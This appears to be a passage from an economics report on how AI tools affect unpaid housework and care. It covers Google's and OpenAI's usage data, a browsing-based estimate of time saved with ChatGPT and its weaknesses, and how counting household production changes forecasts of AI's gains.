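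In the Italian data, the strongest predictor of fatigue was dissatisfaction with how the couple divided the organising. An AI assistant that made the organising faster but left all of it to the mother might therefore help her less than a partner who took on half. Men were generally satisfied when their partner organised the housework but less satisfied when she organised the children's activities, possibly because some fathers would like to do more of that work.

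People with more education and income can more easily pay someone else to provide care, but Ahmed and Hegewisch find that they tend to spend more time on it themselves, especially the men. They conclude that having time for care depends partly on having money and a good job. The difference is small, though. After adjusting for age, marital status, paid work and household size, they estimate that people with a bachelor's degree spend about 17 minutes a day more on care than people with only a high school diploma.

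Care should still count as work. Folbre (2024), in *Care Provision and the Boundaries of Production*, argues that unpaid services typically add to output and living standards whether or not the person providing them enjoys it. GDP likewise includes teachers' work even when they enjoy it. But enjoyment does affect the benefit of automating an hour of care. For a parent who loves bath time, that benefit could be zero or negative, however well a machine could do it.

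### What AI tools do for carers

Current tools mostly help with information. Cooper, a sociologist at Stanford University, describes assistants that summarise emails from a child's school, pick out what needs doing and send reminders. For someone with an elderly father, an AI agent can track his medicines, watch for warning signs and draft emails to his doctors. PwC also mentions wearable monitors that alert carers to problems.

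These tools suit the parts of care that are easiest to list as tasks, so they could save caregivers a meaningful amount of time without changing most of their week. AARP estimates that the average caregiver spends 27 hours a week on care. If, for illustration, a fifth of that were paperwork and appointments and an assistant halved it, the caregiver would save 2.7 hours, or 10%. The rest includes washing, dressing and lifting, which would require a robot. Robots still fail at most household tasks, and helping a frail person out of a bath leaves much less room for error than loading a dishwasher.

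AI could also improve care without saving time. An untrained man cleaning his wife's feeding tube might do it more safely, though more slowly, with an assistant that talks him through the steps. Exposure scores reflect only time saved, so they would not include this benefit. But a wrong instruction could do serious harm.

To find out whether such tools reduce carers' hours or strain, researchers would have to compare people who have them with people who don't. The largest figure in circulation is a projection instead. PwC projects $330 billion in value from AI support for unpaid household work, including lower stress as well as time saved, assuming 40% of people adopt it. That is an estimate of what the tools would be worth if they worked as expected, so it can't show whether they do.

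Cooper doubts that AI tools will free women from the work. She cites the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, who argued that washing machines and vacuum cleaners increased housewives' work by raising standards of cleanliness. More recently, constant connection has left women feeling that they are always on duty. The same could happen with AI. If an assistant makes it easy to plan a healthy, varied school lunch every day, parents may start to feel that they should. A monitor that alerts a daughter whenever her father gets up at night might make him safer but leave her on call for 24 hours instead of four.

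Past appliances are an imperfect guide, because a washing machine still needed someone to decide when to run it, while an agent can make some of those decisions itself. But the monitor shows why a trial should also record time on call and how well carers sleep. If it recorded only minutes spent on tasks, it could show time saved even though the carer's life had become harder.

### Counting care when its score is low

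A researcher who accepts every objection above might give supervisory care an exposure score of zero, which may well be right for today's AI. The hours should still go into the total, because scoring an hour at zero has a different effect from leaving it out.

The earlier illustration, with an exposure of 0.5 for paid work and 0.1 for unpaid work, gave an average of 0.36 for men and 0.29 for women. It left out supervisory care. Adding that care at half weight, with a score of zero, gives:

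| | Hours of work a day | Exposed hours | Average exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, without supervisory care | 5.90 | 2.12 | 0.36 |
| Men, with supervisory care | 6.45 | 2.12 | 0.33 |
| Women, without supervisory care | 5.99 | 1.74 | 0.29 |
| Women, with supervisory care | 6.84 | 1.74 | 0.25 |

AI could help with the same number of hours as before, but those hours are a smaller share of the work people do, especially for women. The extra hours overlap with cooking, paid work and leisure, so these totals measure work done, not the length of the day. Researchers who need a day to add up to 24 hours can report time on call separately.

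Care would also become a larger share of unpaid work if automation proceeded as experts expect. In the 2025 diaries, care made up 24% of the time women spent on housework and care. The expert panel forecast that 44% of housework time but only 28% of care time would be automated within ten years. If that happened, care would make up 29% of the remaining time, not counting the time women spend on call.

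## What do people use AI for at home, and does it save them time?

People use chatbots at home mainly to look things up, learn and plan. They ask much less about cooking, cleaning and childcare than the hours they spend on these tasks would suggest. It is less clear whether chatbots save them time, because the large surveys measure time saved with AI only in paid work, and the most detailed study of households infers the savings from the websites people visit.

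### Matching conversations to time diaries

The fullest data on home use come from Google. Iscenko and colleagues sampled 14.65 million interactions with the company's AI products over two weeks in April 2026. To study home use, they kept about 10 million interactions from the Gemini app and AI Mode, which answers Google searches conversationally. They excluded requests from software that calls the models directly, because those are more likely to be for work.

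Software stripped out personal details and then sorted the conversations in three steps:

1. A classifier separated work from everything else.
2. A Gemini model summarised each conversation, and a clustering program grouped similar summaries. It discarded any group with fewer than 10 users.
3. A model matched each non-work group to an activity in the American Time Use Survey (ATUS), first to a broad category and then to narrower ones.

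If enough people asked how to get red wine out of a carpet, for example, their questions would form a group, which the model might place under Interior Cleaning.

The narrow categories are less reliable than the broad ones, partly because a summary may not show whom a question is for. If a father asks for a simple explanation of fractions to help his daughter with her homework, ATUS would count his time as childcare, but the model would probably file his question under education because it looks like a pupil's. The data may therefore understate how much people use AI to look after children.

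### What people ask about

Work accounted for 13.5% of the conversations and everything else for 86.5%. To see where people use AI most, Iscenko and colleagues compared conversations in the United States with the time Americans spend on each activity:

representation ratio = share of non-work conversations ÷ share of waking, non-work time

Suppose people spend 0.1% of that time, about four hours a year, dealing with government, and 2% of their conversations are about it. The ratio is 2 ÷ 0.1, or 20.

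| Category | Share of all conversations worldwide | US conversations relative to time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Socialising, relaxing and leisure | 26.4% | Roughly in proportion |
| Education | 20.7% | 5.8 times as high |
| Work | 13.5% | Not compared |
| Household activities | 11% | Roughly in proportion |
| Consumer purchases | 5.2% | Nearly 3 times as high |
| Professional and personal care services | 4.8% | More than 7 times as high |
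| Government and civic tasks | Small | Almost 20 times as high |
| Caring for household members | Small | Lower |
| Eating and drinking | Small | About 18 times lower |

Leisure and education make up more than half of the 86.5%, so that figure doesn't measure how much AI helps with housework. The three categories closest to unpaid work (household activities, purchases and services) add up to 21% of conversations, which is still a larger share than paid work.

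Household activities are roughly in proportion because the category combines two very different kinds of task. People ask a lot about managing the household, such as budgets, bills and grocery lists, and about repairing appliances. They ask relatively little about cleaning, laundry and preparing food, which a chatbot can't do for them, and those questions tend to be about planning.

Google also reports that AI conversations span activities that make up 98% of Americans' waking hours. This is less impressive than it sounds, because an activity counts as covered if the sample includes conversations about it. A few questions about washing wool are enough to cover all the hours Americans spend on laundry.

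About half of the conversations about government, medical, legal and financial matters take place outside nine-to-five office hours. Iscenko and colleagues suggest that AI in effect keeps these offices open around the clock. But office hours make up only 40 of the 112 hours a week that someone who sleeps eight hours a night is awake, so people have these conversations more often per hour when offices are open. A parent who can get an answer about a school application at ten at night still gains convenience, but may not save any time.

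### What the ratio leaves out

The representation ratio compares conversations with hours, which measure different things. Someone might ask one question about oven temperature during an hour of cooking, then fifteen during half an hour on a visa form. The ratio would make AI look much more important for the form, which may be right, but the number of questions doesn't prove it. The ratio is also unstable for activities that take very little time, because a small error in the time share changes the result a lot.

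The sample covers only some of Google's products, leaving out Google Translate, Google Maps and the AI summaries that appear above ordinary search results. AI Mode is part of a search engine, so people may ask it the kinds of questions they used to type into a search box, such as which washing machine to buy. That would help explain why shopping and research rank so high.

The American pattern is not a good guide to the rest of the world, because people in richer countries devote a larger share of their conversations to household tasks, while people in poorer countries devote a larger share to education.

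The data's main limitation is that they show what people asked but not what happened next. Iscenko and colleagues say a completed conversation doesn't guarantee that the user saved time. They also say there is no definitive causal evidence on how much time AI saves at home, so their estimate of its dollar value starts from assumed savings.

### What ChatGPT users do

In OpenAI's data, too, most ChatGPT use is unrelated to work. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, cover messages from individual ChatGPT accounts and exclude business accounts and Codex, the company's coding tool. Iscenko and colleagues cite a non-work share of about 69% from this source. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, which summarises a 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations, gives about 70%.

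The gap between OpenAI's 70% and Google's 86.5% is probably due more to differences between the products than between their users. Google's figure includes a search tool, while many people use ChatGPT to write and edit at work. Both companies leave out most of their business customers, so their figures overstate the share of all AI use that happens at home.

Shares of messages don't show how many people use AI, either, because a few heavy users can send a large part of the total, so surveys are a useful check. A University of Iowa (2026) survey of 1,000 Americans in December 2025 found that, among people who knew about generative AI, over half had used it in their personal lives, compared with 35% at work.

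OpenAI doesn't sort messages into ATUS categories, so its figures can't show how much ChatGPT helps with housework. But it separates "asking", when users want information or advice, from "doing", when they want ChatGPT to produce something. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it, and asking remains the largest category outside work.

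Whether AI saves time at home depends on what people would have done without it. If ChatGPT writes a complaint to the council, it replaces writing that somebody would otherwise have done. If a man asks it whether his roast chicken is safe to eat, it may replace a web search, or he may not otherwise have checked. In the second case, he spends slightly longer on dinner but may avoid food poisoning.

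### Browsing before and after ChatGPT

To find out whether AI changes how people spend their time, researchers need data on what people do when they aren't using a chatbot. Blank and Schubert, with Miao Ben Zhang, used data from Comscore, a company that measures internet audiences. Households let Comscore install tracking software on their computers in return for incentives such as free programs. The data show which websites more than 200,000 US households visited from 2021 to 2024, and for how long. For their main results, the researchers compared the browsing of 42,886 households in 2024 with the same households' browsing in 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

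A language model labelled the 160,000 most visited sites as productive, leisure or mixed. Google and Amazon count as productive, Facebook as leisure and YouTube as mixed. Productive uses include shopping, education, job search, childcare and looking up health information.

The model also listed the five main activities on each site and judged how many ChatGPT could help with. Wikipedia scored five out of five, the job site Indeed four, Google three and Facebook zero. Blank and Schubert used these scores to measure each household's exposure:

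household exposure = share of 2021 browsing time spent on sites that score four or five

Suppose a household browsed for ten hours a month in 2021, with five hours on YouTube (which scores one), three and a half on Google, one on Wikipedia and half an hour on Indeed. Only Wikipedia and Indeed count, so its exposure would be 1.5 ÷ 10, or 0.15. The sample average was 0.107.

More exposed households were more likely to take up ChatGPT. By the end of 2024, 20% of households in the most exposed third had used it on their home computer, compared with 12% in the least exposed third.

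### Separating ChatGPT's effect from everything else

The simplest test is to compare households that used ChatGPT with similar ones that didn't. Between 2022 and 2024, productive browsing grew by about 71% more among users than among non-users, and leisure browsing by about 48% more. This comparison shows no sign that ChatGPT shifted people from tasks to leisure.

But people may take up ChatGPT because something else in their lives has changed. A woman who loses her job might start using it for cover letters and also spend more time on job sites, but ChatGPT would not have caused the extra browsing. Blank and Schubert therefore used 2021 exposure as an instrument, meaning something that affects later changes in people's browsing only by affecting whether they adopt ChatGPT. They compared households of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area and adjusted for the broad types of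 site each household visited in 2021.

The calculation has two steps, both for an increase of one unit in the logarithm of exposure:

- The chance of having used ChatGPT rises by 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points.
- Leisure browsing rises by 0.029 in logarithms, or about 3%, and productive browsing doesn't change.

If exposure affects leisure only through ChatGPT, then the whole 3% comes from the extra 1.9% of households that adopted it. Dividing 0.029 by 0.019 gives about 1.5 (the exact estimate is 1.512). Converted from logarithms, that means about 4.5 times as much leisure browsing.

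| Change among ChatGPT users, 2022 to 2024 | Simple comparison | Using 2021 exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Leisure browsing | +48% | 4.5 times as much |
| Productive browsing | +71% | +1% |
| All browsing | +66% | 3.5 times as much |

These estimates are very imprecise. Calculated from the published statistics, the 95% confidence interval for leisure browsing runs from about 1.1 to 18 times as much. The interval for productive browsing runs from a fall of almost two-thirds to nearly a tripling, so "no change in productive browsing" means only that the data couldn't detect a change.

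Browsing data provide better evidence that people use ChatGPT for tasks. In the half-hours when households visited it, 80% of their browsing was on productive sites, 25 percentage points more than among similar households that never used it. Search engines' share of browsing also fell after people adopted ChatGPT, which suggests it replaced some searches.

But many of these tasks aren't unpaid work. The sites that stood out around ChatGPT visits included school platforms, study aids such as Quizlet, and Indeed. Under Reid's test, studying for your own exam isn't unpaid work because nobody can do it for you. Any efficiency gain therefore goes partly to students and job seekers, and is weak evidence about household chores.

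### From browsing time to an efficiency gain

Browsing data show how long people spent on a task but not how much they got done. To estimate efficiency, Blank and Schubert used a model in which households divide their time online between productive tasks and leisure.

The model requires an estimate of how people split extra time online between productive and leisure browsing. Blank and Schubert estimated this using rainfall, which keeps people indoors. When total browsing rises by 10%, productive browsing rises by about 9.3% and leisure browsing by about 13.7%. Productive browsing therefore normally grows about 0.68 times as fast as leisure browsing.

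The calculation, in logarithms, goes as follows:

- Leisure browsing rose by 1.512.
- Productive browsing should therefore have risen by 0.68 × 1.512, or about 1.02.
- It actually rose by 0.01, which leaves a gap of 1.01.

The gap, converted from logarithms, is a factor of 2.76. In the model, the gap arises because ChatGPT makes productive tasks 176% more efficient. The lower estimate of 76% comes from assuming that ChatGPT also made leisure browsing more efficient, by half as much.

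If people get 2.76 times as much done in an hour, each task takes 36% of the time it used to (1 ÷ 2.76), a saving of 64%. If they get 76% more done, each task takes 57% of the time (1 ÷ 1.76), a saving of 43%. An hour spent comparing insurance policies would shrink to between 22 and 34 minutes.

In an invented example, a household spent six hours a week on productive browsing and one hour on leisure browsing in 2022. After adopting ChatGPT, it still spends six hours on productive browsing, but four and a half on leisure browsing. Faster tasks have not given the household more free time, since productive browsing takes as long as before. The model predicts that productive browsing would have grown to almost 17 hours without ChatGPT, and counts the difference as time saved.

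That prediction depends on why the household now spends so much longer at the computer, which the model doesn't explain. Blank and Schubert suggest that ChatGPT frees time that people then spend on leisure. But productive browsing didn't fall, so the extra three and a half hours must have come from something else, such as television, sleep or time on the phone.

### How much the 76% to 176% depends on assumptions

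Blank and Schubert describe their figure as a "scaled" gain, and the scaling matters. In their model, people do more of a task when it gets faster, and this uses up most of the time they save. The scaled figure measures only the drop in time that is left over:

(1 − η) × ln(1 + δ) = 1.01

Here δ is the true gain in efficiency and η measures how strongly people respond to it by doing more. With η at about 0.84, as in the preferred version of the model, productive tasks would have to become about 500 times as fast to produce the 176% figure and about 30 times as fast to produce the 76% figure. Neither speedup is believable for a chatbot from 2024. The 43% to 64% is better understood as a fall in total time compared with the model's prediction than as the time saved on each task.

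The lower figure also depends on a setting that Blank and Schubert couldn't estimate from their data, which controls how strongly people respond on average across all online activities. They considered values from 0.73 to 1.07 and chose 0.9 because it is the midpoint. If leisure browsing gets half the efficiency gain of productive browsing, the results are:

| Value of the setting | Scaled efficiency gain | Equivalent time saving |
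|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 174% | 64% |
| 0.90 | 76% | 43% |
| 1.00 | 29% | 22% |
| 1.07 | 1% | 1% |

Blank and Schubert argue that values near the top of the range are unlikely because total browsing rose a lot while productive browsing didn't. Their argument is reasonable if the rise in total browsing is real, but the evidence for that rise comes from the same uncertain estimates as the rest of the calculation.

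### Is earlier browsing a valid instrument?

These results all assume that a household's 2021 browsing affected its later leisure browsing only through ChatGPT. This assumption has some support. Households with high and low exposure followed similar trends in the year before ChatGPT came out, and their leisure browsing diverged mainly in 2024, when ChatGPT use was growing fastest.

Those checks can't rule out changes that happened later for other reasons. Suppose two families spent the same amount of time on education sites in 2021. One had a teenager who revised on Quizlet, which scores five, and the other had a younger child who used Instructure, a platform for schools, which scores three. By 2024 the teenager may have finished school and started gaming on the family computer, while the younger child is still doing homework. The first family would then have both higher exposure and a larger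 rise in leisure browsing, even if nobody in either home had used ChatGPT.

Even a small effect of this kind would greatly distort the estimate, because the method divides it by 0.019. If more exposed households would have increased their leisure browsing by 1% anyway, the estimated effect of ChatGPT would be too high by 0.01 ÷ 0.019, or 0.53, which is about a third of the whole estimate.

The results by income group suggest that something like this may be happening. Among low-income households, the estimate implies that ChatGPT increased leisure browsing by a factor of about 90. Among middle- and high-income households, the increase was much smaller and not statistically significant. So large an effect from trying a chatbot is hard to believe, especially as ChatGPT took up only about 0.4% of all browsing time by the end of 2024. If all of that time came from the 16% of households that had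 tried it, they spent roughly 2.5% of their browsing time on it.

ChatGPT may still have saved people time. The simple comparison has its own problems, and the half-hour data suggest that ChatGPT replaced some searching. But the 43% to 64% range is too uncertain to use as a general estimate of time saved at home.

### Phones and offline chores

The Comscore data cover home computers but not phones. If a woman plans her meals by talking to ChatGPT on her phone at the supermarket, the data include neither the conversation nor any time it saves. If she moves her online banking to her phone, her recorded productive browsing at home falls, though she may spend as long on banking as before.

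Missing data on phone use can also inflate the estimated effect. Suppose that higher exposure raised ChatGPT use by 3.8 percentage points, but half of the new users used it only on phones, so the data show a rise of 1.9 points. The true effect per user would then be half the estimate, about 0.76 log points, so leisure browsing would have doubled rather than risen 4.5-fold.

The data cover only on-screen activity, which excludes almost all cooking, cleaning, lifting and supervising. According to UCLA Anderson Review's summary of the research, Blank and his co-authors discourage using it to draw conclusions about unpaid hours as a whole.

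Even if the estimates are right, they imply a modest saving for the whole household. Suppose, for illustration, that two of the 17.8 hours a week in Google's calculation are spent on online tasks and that AI cuts them by 43% to 64%. AI would then save between 52 and 77 minutes a week, or 5% to 7% of the total, which is close to the top of the range that Iscenko and colleagues assume.

### Surveys that ask about time saved

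A more direct way to measure time savings is to ask people, as economists already do for paid work. FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, draws on a survey that asks workers how many more hours they would have needed last week to do the same work without AI. The FRED Blog says the survey also asks whether people use AI outside work, but the time-savings series covers only working hours.

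The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) has the same limit. A quarter of those who had used AI at work in the last week said it saved them less than an hour, and 31% said one to two hours.

Suh and Oh asked 5,512 South Korean workers in 2025 how AI had changed the time they spent on each of their main tasks. People who had used it in the last week spent an average of 3.8% less time working, but about half of them saved almost nothing. The largest saving was 11.8%, for problem-solving and data analysis. About 6% of tasks took longer, mostly ones that involved physical coordination or handling customer complaints.

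These figures are far below 43% to 64%, partly because they cover the whole working week, not just the tasks that suit a chatbot. Savings at home could be larger or smaller. Housework involves more physical tasks, which AI speeds up least. But people who do their own tax return or fix their own boiler are usually beginners, and Suh and Oh found that less experienced workers saved more time.

It would be easier to ask people how many more hours of household work they would have done last week without AI than to interpret their answers. An employee usually knows what a finished report looks like, but the standard for a week of family meals can change. If a mother uses a chatbot to plan healthier dinners and spends as long cooking as before, her family eats better but she has saved no time. She might still say that AI saved her three hours, because she counts the time it would have taken to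 plan the same menus by hand, which she would never have done.

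## How do predicted welfare gains change when unpaid work is counted?

Counting unpaid work lowers AI's predicted benefits if AI helps less at home than in paid jobs, and raises them if it helps more. Economists can't yet tell which is true because they have no reliable measure of how much time AI saves at home. But they can calculate how much time it would have to save to change a forecast. For a forecast like Acemoglu's, that is about seven and a half minutes per person per week.

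### Growth of extended output

Extended output, which adds household production to GDP, grows at a weighted average of two rates:

growth of extended output = market share × market growth + household share × household growth

Suppose household production makes up 20% of extended output and AI raises market output by 0.7%, close to Acemoglu's ten-year forecast. If AI doesn't change household production, extended output grows by 0.8 × 0.7%, or 0.56%. If AI also lets households produce 2% more in the same hours, extended output grows by 0.56% + 0.2 × 2%, or 0.96%. If household production instead grows by 0.7%, so does extended output, and counting unpaid work doesn't change the growth rate.

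People gain the same number of dollars whether the gain is reported as 0.7% or 0.56%. The second percentage is lower because the total is larger when it includes unpaid work. In the 0.96% case, people also gain from improvements in household production, which a GDP forecast leaves out. Households produce a fifth of output in that example but account for more than 40% of the gain.

The official household share is lower than 20%. Bridgman puts it at 16% for 2024, down from 18% in 2003. With market growth of 0.7%, the two shares give:

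| Gain at home | Household share 20% | Household share 16% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56% | 0.59% |
| 0.5% | 0.66% | 0.67% |
| 0.7% | 0.70% | 0.70% |
| 2% | 0.96% | 0.91% |
| 5% | 1.56% | 1.39% |

A household share near 20% would be reasonable if statisticians counted supervisory care. At half weight and $16.10 an hour, that care is worth about $1.2 trillion a year, which would raise the share to about 19%. Bridgman, Craig and Kanal (2022), in *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts*, explain that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) leaves it out partly because the time-use data don't record it consistently. It is also unclear what wage to use, since being on call usually pays less than doing the job.

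Under either share, extended output grows faster than GDP if AI saves more than 0.7% of household work time. Americans spend about 17.8 hours a week on household work in Google's ATLAS study, so the break-even saving is about seven and a half minutes a week. If savings do fall in the 5 to 53 minutes that Iscenko and colleagues assume, extended output would grow faster than GDP over most of that range.

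A more optimistic forecast for paid work raises the break-even point. Goldman Sachs expects AI to raise labour productivity by 15%. To match that, households would have to do 15% more unpaid work in the same time, equivalent to saving about 2.3 hours a week.

Very fast market growth would also shrink the household share. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), a column by Coyle, cites scenarios from Anthropic in which GDP grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. If household production didn't grow, extended output would at first grow by 2.0%, 4.5% or 12.9%. After ten years at the fastest rate, GDP would be about four times as large, and household production would have fallen from 16% to about 4% of extended output at today's prices. The share would probably fall less at future prices, because cleaners and carers would earn more in a richer economy. Even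 so, counting unpaid work changes forecasts most when they predict small market gains.

### Why the household accounts can't supply the gain

The official household accounts can't show how much AI raises output at home, because they value unpaid work mainly by the hours it takes.

Suppose AI helps a family cook its usual 20 meals in 18 hours instead of 20. The family is better off, but accounts that value household work by the hours spent on it now value the family's cooking 10% lower. Measured household production falls if the family spends the two saved hours reading and stays the same if it spends them cleaning, so the accounts show no gain in either case.

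Adjusting for inflation doesn't solve this. Bridgman and colleagues deflate household production with a price index for services, which removes price changes but can't show that the same meals took less time. An economist therefore needs a separate estimate of time saved to use the formula.

### Google's estimate in dollars

Iscenko and colleagues avoid the problem by putting a price on the hours saved, whatever people then do with them. Their lowest estimate works as follows:

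- The average American spends 17.8 hours a week on household work.
- A saving of 0.5% is about 5 minutes a week, or 4.6 hours a year.
- At $12.02 an hour, that is worth $56 a year per person.
- Across about 268 million adults, it comes to $14.9 billion a year.

A 2% saving is worth just under $60 billion, and a 5% saving about $149 billion, or about 0.5% of GDP. Acemoglu's 0.66% would be worth about $190 billion a year, so the top of Google's range is more than three-quarters of his forecast for the whole paid economy.

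The study's summary gives a different figure, about $100 billion for a saving of 30 minutes a week. The inputs above give $84 billion for all adults, since 30 minutes a week is 26 hours a year, worth $313 per person at $12.02 an hour. Reaching $100 billion would require a wage of about $14.40 or a population of about 320 million.

The wage is also out of date. Iscenko and colleagues describe the $12.02 as BEA's replacement wage and say they deliberately didn't adjust it for five years of inflation. BEA's wage for household workers was $10.93 in 2019 and $12.71 in 2020, according to Bridgman and colleagues, so $12.02 falls between the two. The table shows the annual value of the same savings at other wages:

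| Wage | 0.5% saved (5 minutes a week) | 2% saved (21 minutes) | 30 minutes saved | 5% saved (53 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $7.25, federal minimum | $9 billion | $36 billion | $50 billion | $90 billion |
| $12.02, used by Google | $15 billion | $60 billion | $84 billion | $149 billion |
| $19, roughly GAO's average | $24 billion | $94 billion | $132 billion | $236 billion |
| $20.41, AARP's rate for family care | $25 billion | $101 billion | $142 billion | $253 billion |

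The assumed time saving affects the result more than the wage does, because the largest saving in the table is ten times the smallest, while the highest wage is less than three times the lowest. Hertog and colleagues estimated a saving of 50% to 60% for software and robots together, which would be worth $1.5 to $1.8 trillion a year even at a wage of $12.02.

Google's estimates assume that all adults together do about 248 billion hours of unpaid work a year, worth about $3.0 trillion at $12.02 an hour. Bridgman's official account values household production at $5.6 trillion. Google's lower wage explains part of the difference. BEA also counts the use of appliances and time spent travelling for household tasks, and its total for 2020 was 308 billion hours. Using the official value could nearly double Google's estimates.

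A single wage also undervalues some of what AI does at home. Iscenko and colleagues point out that help with legal and tax questions would be paid at a higher rate. They count half an hour that a chatbot saves on an insurance appeal as $6, but a professional would charge far more for half an hour of the same work.

The lowest estimate may overstate the benefit in another way. A saving of 0.5% is 46 seconds a day, which is too short to do much with. If all 268 million people saved that much, the total would be large, but few of them would notice the difference. The same total would be more useful if a few people saved several hours a week and most saved nothing.

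### What users say chatbots are worth

Another way to estimate the missing benefit is to ask people how much they would have to be paid to give up AI. Their answers measure consumer surplus, which is the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. This surplus can be large for free products, and GDP doesn't record most of the value of those products.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed about 2,000 American users of AI chatbots in March 2026. They offered each person one randomly chosen sum, between $1 and $500, to go without every chatbot for a month. From the share who refused each offer, they estimated a demand curve. The average user would need $124.50 a month. The total is

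$124.50 × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172 billion a year

The same method gave an estimate of $116 billion in July 2025, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports $183 billion for July 2026. Most of the increase up to March 2026 came from users valuing the tools more highly. Since then, the number of users has grown and the average valuation has fallen slightly.

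Users' valuations vary widely around the average. Half of users would give up chatbots for a month for about $11.40, and if everyone valued them at that amount, the total would be only about $16 billion. The larger figure is still the right measure of the total value to users, but it depends on a minority who said they would need hundreds of dollars. About 12% refused even $500, and the calculation caps values at that amount, so the true average could be higher. But the offers were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they would really lose access.

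Iscenko and colleagues say their range is "not completely out of line" with the $172 billion, but this is weak support because the two figures measure different things and Google's depends on an assumed saving.

The Google and Stanford estimates can't be added together because they overlap. Suppose a woman saves half an hour a week by planning meals with a chatbot. At $12.02 an hour, Google's method counts this as $26 a month. When the Stanford researchers ask how much money she would need to give up the chatbot for a month, she says $50. That figure includes the same half hour, along with the help she gets with work emails and the stories she writes with it for fun. Adding the two figures would count the meal planning twice.

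The Stanford figure also includes benefits at work, where nearly half of the respondents use AI. Some of those benefits may already be in GDP, for example if an employee finishes more reports and the firm sells more. Adding the $172 billion to a GDP forecast could therefore count some of AI's value twice. To estimate the gains in unpaid work alone, the researchers would have to ask people to give up AI only for household tasks. Respondents would find that hard to imagine, and the researchers could not enforce it.

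### Putting free chatbots into the accounts

Statisticians are looking for ways to count free AI services in GDP and productivity figures, and BEA (2026) has highlighted a working paper on how to do so. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, note that OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service in May 2025, out of an estimated 400 million weekly users. The value the other users got from it didn't appear in household consumption.

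Statisticians could value a free service by what it costs the company to provide, by what people say they would accept to give it up, or by the price of the paid version. The results could differ greatly. If a subscription costs $20 a month, using the paid price would value the use of 115 million Americans at about $28 billion a year, compared with $172 billion from the Stanford experiment.

Households also use chatbots to produce things. Extended accounts should therefore treat a chatbot that plans meals as an input, as they do groceries. Otherwise they would count its value twice, once on its own and again in the better meals it helped to produce.

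### When a paid service moves into the home

AI can reduce GDP while making people better off if households use it to do things they used to pay for. In Coyle's probate example, a family uses a free chatbot instead of a £12,000 lawyer, and GDP stays the same as long as the lawyers immediately find equally productive work. GDP would fall if they found less valuable work, or none. If the family spent 40 hours on probate and valued its time at £15 an hour, that time would be worth £600.

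| Value of the lawyers' new work | Change in GDP | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| £12,000 | £0 | +£11,400 |
| £9,000 | −£3,000 | +£8,400 |
| £3,000 | −£9,000 | +£2,400 |
| £0 | −£12,000 | −£600 |

The welfare column is the value of the lawyers' new work minus the value of the family's time, since someone completes the probate in every row. GDP falls and welfare rises when the new work is worth between £600 and £12,000. If the lawyers find no new work, the family gains £11,400 and the lawyers lose £12,000, a net loss of £600, leaving aside any pleasure the lawyers take in the free time.

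Coyle and colleagues similarly argue that an innovation can appear to lower productivity in official statistics by moving activity into the home, where statisticians don't measure it properly. In the second row, the lawyers produce £9,000 of output in the time they previously took to produce £12,000. Measured productivity falls even though the family has both its probate and £12,000 to spend on something else.

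Extended accounts don't necessarily correct this. If statisticians value the family's probate work by the hours it takes, they add back only £600. In the second row, they would then record a loss of £2,400 when people are £8,400 better off. Valuing the finished job at the lawyer's price would instead add £12,000 and give a gain of £9,000, much closer to the true figure. But £12,000 may not remain the right price for long once law firms have to compete with free chatbots.

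An estimate of time saved, like Google's, is even worse at measuring the benefit here, because AI has increased the family's unpaid work. The family now spends 40 hours on something that used to take a few meetings with a lawyer. The benefit is the £12,000 it didn't have to pay.

Such shifts began well before generative AI. Coyle mentions online banking, travel booking and supermarket self-checkouts, which turned paid work into unpaid work. She thinks most of these changes were valuable to consumers. The self-checkout is the least convincing example, because shoppers who scan their own groceries gain little unless the queue is shorter or the shop passes on its savings.

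During the pandemic, a large amount of work moved into the home. Bridgman and colleagues found that Americans' total hours of household production rose from 300 billion in 2019 to 308 billion in 2020, mainly because many women stopped working for pay. Women without jobs did about nine more hours of household production a week than employed women, and the difference for men was about five hours. After adjusting for inflation, extended output, which includes household production, fell only slightly, much less than GDP.

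Before that adjustment, the value of household labour rose about 19%. Longer hours account for about 3 percentage points of that, and the rest came from the increase in the wage that BEA used, from $10.93 to $12.71. That wage was an uncertain guide to the value of household work at the time, because the replacement-cost method assumes that people can move freely between paid and unpaid work until an extra hour is worth the same in both, and quarantine rules prevented some people from doing so. A smaller fall in extended output also doesn't mean that losing a job did little harm, even to someone who cooked more.

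### When unpaid work moved into the market

The opposite shift, from unpaid to paid work, made growth look faster than it was in the 1970s and 1980s. Coyle notes that more married women in countries such as Britain and the United States took paid jobs in those decades. GDP included what they produced in those jobs but did not subtract what they stopped producing at home.

Suppose a woman in 1975 took a factory job for $9,000 a year and paid a neighbour $4,000 to look after her child. The neighbour was at home with her own child anyway. GDP rose by $13,000, but only $9,000 of that was new. The other $4,000, nearly a third of the measured growth, paid for care the child had already been getting for free.

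Folbre says in Osmonbekov's article that this "artificially boosted" the growth rate. From 1965 to 2020, GDP grew by an average of 6.3% a year, or 6.1% with household work included, and the gap adds up to about 11% over the 55 years. Folbre also says that a second salary raises a household's income on paper, but the family may spend part of it replacing work it used to do itself.

However, buying replacements explains only part of the change. *Disaggregated Household Production* finds that cooking was the only household service to shift strongly to the market, whose share rose from 12% in 1965 to 29% in 2019. Families outsourced cleaning and childcare much less. Bridgman attributes the relative decline of household production mainly to the growth of services that households rarely provide, such as health care.

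People also spent fewer hours on housework, partly because washing machines and other appliances made it faster. The accounts treat fewer hours as less output, even if the clothes are just as clean. True growth in extended output may therefore have been higher than 6.1%, and GDP may have overstated growth by less than the two figures suggest. If AI reduced the time housework takes, the accounts would record that as less output too.

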